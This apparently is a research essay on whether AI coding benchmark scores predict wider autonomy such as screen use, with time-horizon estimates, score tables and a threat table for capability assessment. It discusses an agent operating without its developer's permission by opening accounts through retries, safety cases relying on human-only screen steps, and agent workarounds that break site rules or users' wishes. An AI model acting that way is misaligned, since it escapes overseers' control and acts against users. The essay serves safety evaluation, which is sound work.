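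Describing the failures as "disconnected from raw coding ability" goes too far. The supplier filter was bad code that a competent reviewer would have rejected. GPT-5's business plans were about as good as Sonnet 4.5's, or better, but it scored lower throughout because it was technically weaker and got more API calls wrong. The hardest allocation problems were also difficult for people working without a computer, so an agent that had written a proper optimisation program might have solved more of them.

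The study therefore shows that coding skill wasn't enough for these jobs, but it doesn't show that coding skill was unimportant. The study is also small, with 20 scenarios in the main comparison, and the models it tested are now old. Business workflows still seem difficult for newer models. In November 2026, the highest score listed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* for AutomationBench, a test of such workflows, is 53.9%.

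### Time horizons for software and for screens

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the most direct comparison of coding with screen use over time, though it is now more than a year old. It applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and WebArena, which tests web tasks. At that ratio, a software horizon of 100 minutes would correspond to a computer-use horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes.

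Epoch AI pointed out the same contrast around that time. The best systems solved a little over 40% of OSWorld's tasks, which took people a median of 112 seconds, while METR's software results suggested that models could do tasks that take people an hour or more.

Time horizons for computer use were much shorter than those for software but were growing about as fast. The 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the lag. If both trends had continued, an assessor in 2025 could therefore have used coding scores to forecast computer-use ability two years later. METR had too few examples of domains where AI performed poorly to know whether performance in them would catch up or stall.

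Misplaced clicks explain only part of the gap. On WebArena, agents could read the page's structure as text, yet their time horizon was about as short as on OSWorld. The estimates are also rough, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer.

In September 2026, METR's page on time horizons still referred readers to the 2025 analysis for other domains. Newer scores allow a rough update with the same formula:

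p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR used a β of about 0.6 for benchmarks with only an overall score. It also lengthened OSWorld's task times to account for the people who failed, so 112 seconds becomes 155. The table treats every task in a benchmark as if it had the median length.

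| Model and test | Typical human time | Score | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld-Verified | 155 s | 83.4% | 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0 (full completion) | 96 min | 20.6% | 20 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1, OSWorld 2.0 (full completion) | 96 min | 41.7% | 65 min |

The two estimates for Opus 4.8 agree surprisingly well for such different tests, though some of that is probably luck. In May 2026, when METR published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it added a notice that its software measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Sixteen hours is 48 times as long as 20 minutes and about 15 times as long as 65 minutes. Computer use has improved greatly since 2025, but it probably still lags far behind software. These ratios give only an idea of the scale, because they compare different models and agents could use code on both versions of OSWorld.

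Even within software, the length of a task doesn't determine whether a model can do it. GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If success varies this much between software tasks of similar length, it probably varies at least as much between software and other work.

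### Coding and screen scores for the same models

If coding were a good proxy for autonomy, a model that codes better than another would usually also be better at other computer work. The next table compares models that took the same pair of tests.

| Model | Coding test | Score | Other test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.1% | OSWorld-Verified | 79.5% |
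| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierSWE v2 | 65.5% | OSWorld 2.0, partial | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | FrontierSWE v2 | 56.3% | OSWorld 2.0, partial | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierSWE v2 | 65.5% | AutomationBench | 41.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierSWE v2 | 61.2% | AutomationBench | 53.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | AutomationBench | 51.4% |

Coding scores alone would have ranked most of the following pairs of models wrongly. GPT-5.4 scores 25 points higher than Qwen-UI-Agent in the terminal but slightly lower on the desktop. GPT-6 Astra beats Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon at coding but trails both on the other test. The exception is Fable 5.2, which beats Astra on both of its tests.

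These comparisons have several weaknesses. Qwen-UI-Agent used shell commands in most OSWorld tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic ran different versions of OSWorld 2.0, and AutomationBench tests business workflows rather than screen use specifically. The scores for GPT-5.4 are second-hand. The Terminal-Bench score comes from *System Card*, a Hacker News post by be7a (2026), and the OSWorld score comes from *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results.

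Wizwand also shows how unreliable such data can be. It lists GPT-5.2 at 8.6% and Gemini 3 Pro at 20.7% on OSWorld-Verified, far below the 41.8% it lists for Qwen-3.5-9B, a small model. Since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are leading general models, their low scores more likely reflect an unsuitable harness than a lack of ability. Including them in a correlation without checking could badly distort the result.

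A strong correlation in a larger table could also be misleading, because nearly all AI scores rise over time. Ivanov and colleagues note that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 49% to 78% during 2025, and that OSWorld scores rose steeply in the same period. New models will usually score higher than old ones on both, even if coding skill contributes nothing to screen use.

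Six invented models show how large this effect can be:

| Year | Model | Coding | Screen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 30 | 24 |
| 2024 | B | 38 | 16 |
| 2025 | C | 50 | 44 |
| 2025 | D | 58 | 36 |
| 2026 | E | 70 | 64 |
| 2026 | F | 78 | 56 |

Within every year, the agent that is better at coding is worse at using a screen. Subtracting each year's average from the scores gives a correlation of −1, although the raw correlation across all six is 0.89, which on its own looks like excellent support for the proxy.

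More generally, suppose both scores follow a straight-line trend and only the date connects them. If the date explains 85% of the variation in each, their correlation will be 0.85.

A rise in coding scores is still a reasonable sign that screen use has improved, as long as developers keep improving both abilities together. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes models' longer time horizons on software tasks to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability, all of which should also help them use a screen. The two abilities may not improve together when a developer trains mainly for one of them, as the very low Terminal-Bench scores of some specialised GUI models suggest.

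An assessor already knows a new model's release date, so a coding score is useful only if it helps predict autonomy better than the date alone. To test this, researchers would compare many models released at about the same time, each in a suitable harness, or remove the effect of release date before calculating the correlation between coding scores and autonomy.

### When one step needs a screen

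Even an excellent programmer gets stuck if one necessary step has no programmatic path, meaning no API, file or command through which to do it. Suppose that a workflow has 20 steps and each has a 95% chance of such a path. If the steps are independent, the chance that code can do the entire workflow is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so only 36% of such workflows can be done by code alone. With 50 steps, it falls to 8%. Long jobs can involve many steps. Yuan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld, although one step of a job may take many calls.

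The 36% estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. On average, each 20-step workflow contains one step that needs a screen. If every workflow contained exactly one, code alone could complete none of them. If all such steps fell in the same 5% of workflows, code could complete the other 95%. These steps probably do cluster, since a single old program without an API can account for many of them, so the true share of workflows that code can complete is likely higher than 36%.

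A hybrid agent can get past this bottleneck without being excellent at using a screen. The next table keeps the same independent 5% of steps and assumes the agent never fails a step it can do in code.

| Success on steps that need a screen | Workflows completed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 95% |

In this example, the agent improves overall only if it gets better at using the screen, because it already does the other steps in code. METR similarly argues that the progress of automation as a whole will probably depend on how fast AI improves at the last skills it lacks.

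However, a better programmer may find ways to do steps in code that a weaker one misses. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 avoided a hotel site's moving pop-up by working out how the site communicated with its server. If such skill raised the share of steps that can be done in code from 95% to 99%, code alone would complete 82% of the workflows. An agent that can do only 95% of steps in code would match this if it succeeded at 80% of the remaining steps on the screen. Programming skill can therefore partly replace screen skill, although some of these workarounds break the site's rules or go against the user's wishes.

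### Which threats depend on a screen?

Whether the bottleneck matters for safety depends on which threats concern the assessor. The table sorts some broad threats by the kind of work they involve.

| Threat | Main work | Where a screen may matter |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research | Programming, experiments, analysis | Rarely, since the company controls its own tools |
| Attacks on computer systems | Finding and exploiting software flaws | Systems that can be reached only through a graphical interface |
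| An agent operates without its developer's permission | Running software, obtaining money and computing power | Opening accounts, payments, identity checks |
| Fraud or influence campaigns | Messages and activity on many websites | Sites that block automated access |
| Rapid replacement of office workers | Work across many applications | Older programs without an API |

Coding ability is most informative about autonomy in AI research, where coding is a large part of the work. Even there, an agent must also choose worthwhile experiments and notice when a result is wrong. Coding ability is least informative about whether agents can replace office workers, because that requires handling many kinds of software and business rules reliably, day after day.

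For the threats in between, it matters how often the agent needs the screen. An agent replacing an office worker may have to use an old accounting program every hour. One trying to operate without permission might need to open an account only once, then do everything else through an API. If it succeeded 30% of the time and could make five independent attempts, it would have an 83% chance of opening the account (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). A success rate too low to be useful to an employer could therefore be enough for this single step, though a site might block the agent after its first failure.

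A person can also do the steps that an agent can't. A criminal could pass an on-screen identity check himself and leave the rest to the agent. A test of complete autonomy would then underestimate the danger, because it would require the agent to do a step that the criminal can do for it.

Some steps, such as granting macOS permission to record the screen, require a screen because their designers wanted a person to make the decision. A safety case that relies on such a step assumes that agents can't operate the screen well enough to complete it. That assumption has become much weaker since 2024.

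### Underestimating and overestimating autonomy

An assessor who tests only one interface may underestimate what a model can do. For example, a test with prepared commands alone would have missed more than half of what GPT-5.4 could do through the screen. Testing the two interfaces separately can also miss what a model can do using both together, as CUA-Master's results on WeaveBench show. A poor harness can also lead to underestimation, which may explain GPT-5.2's score of 8.6%.

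The opposite error is to assume that coding skill carries over to everything else. Applying the software horizon of mid-2025 to screen work would have overestimated the length of screen tasks that models could do by a factor of 40 to 100. The case study by Ivanov and colleagues shows that overestimates are possible even when an agent works entirely through code, because it can write working programs and still order from the wrong supplier.

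An assessor can make both errors in one assessment. Testing a model only in a terminal misses what the model could do with a screen. If the assessor then applies the result to office work in general, they also ignore the business rules and changing information that make such work hard. The two errors may cancel out, but not necessarily.

For decisions about safeguards, an underestimate is usually worse, because a company might release a dangerous model without enough protection. But overestimates can lead to restrictions that protect nobody, and repeated false alarms make people less likely to take the next warning seriously.

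A better test would use tasks that resemble the threat and give the agent code, structured tools and a screen, in a harness that suits the model. The assessor could then remove one of these three at a time. If removing the screen hardly changed the score, a cheaper test in a terminal would probably be enough for that threat, but if the score fell sharply, coding scores would be a poor substitute for the full test. The tasks also need to be long enough to expose failures unrelated to coding or clicking, such as missing a message that changes the job halfway through.
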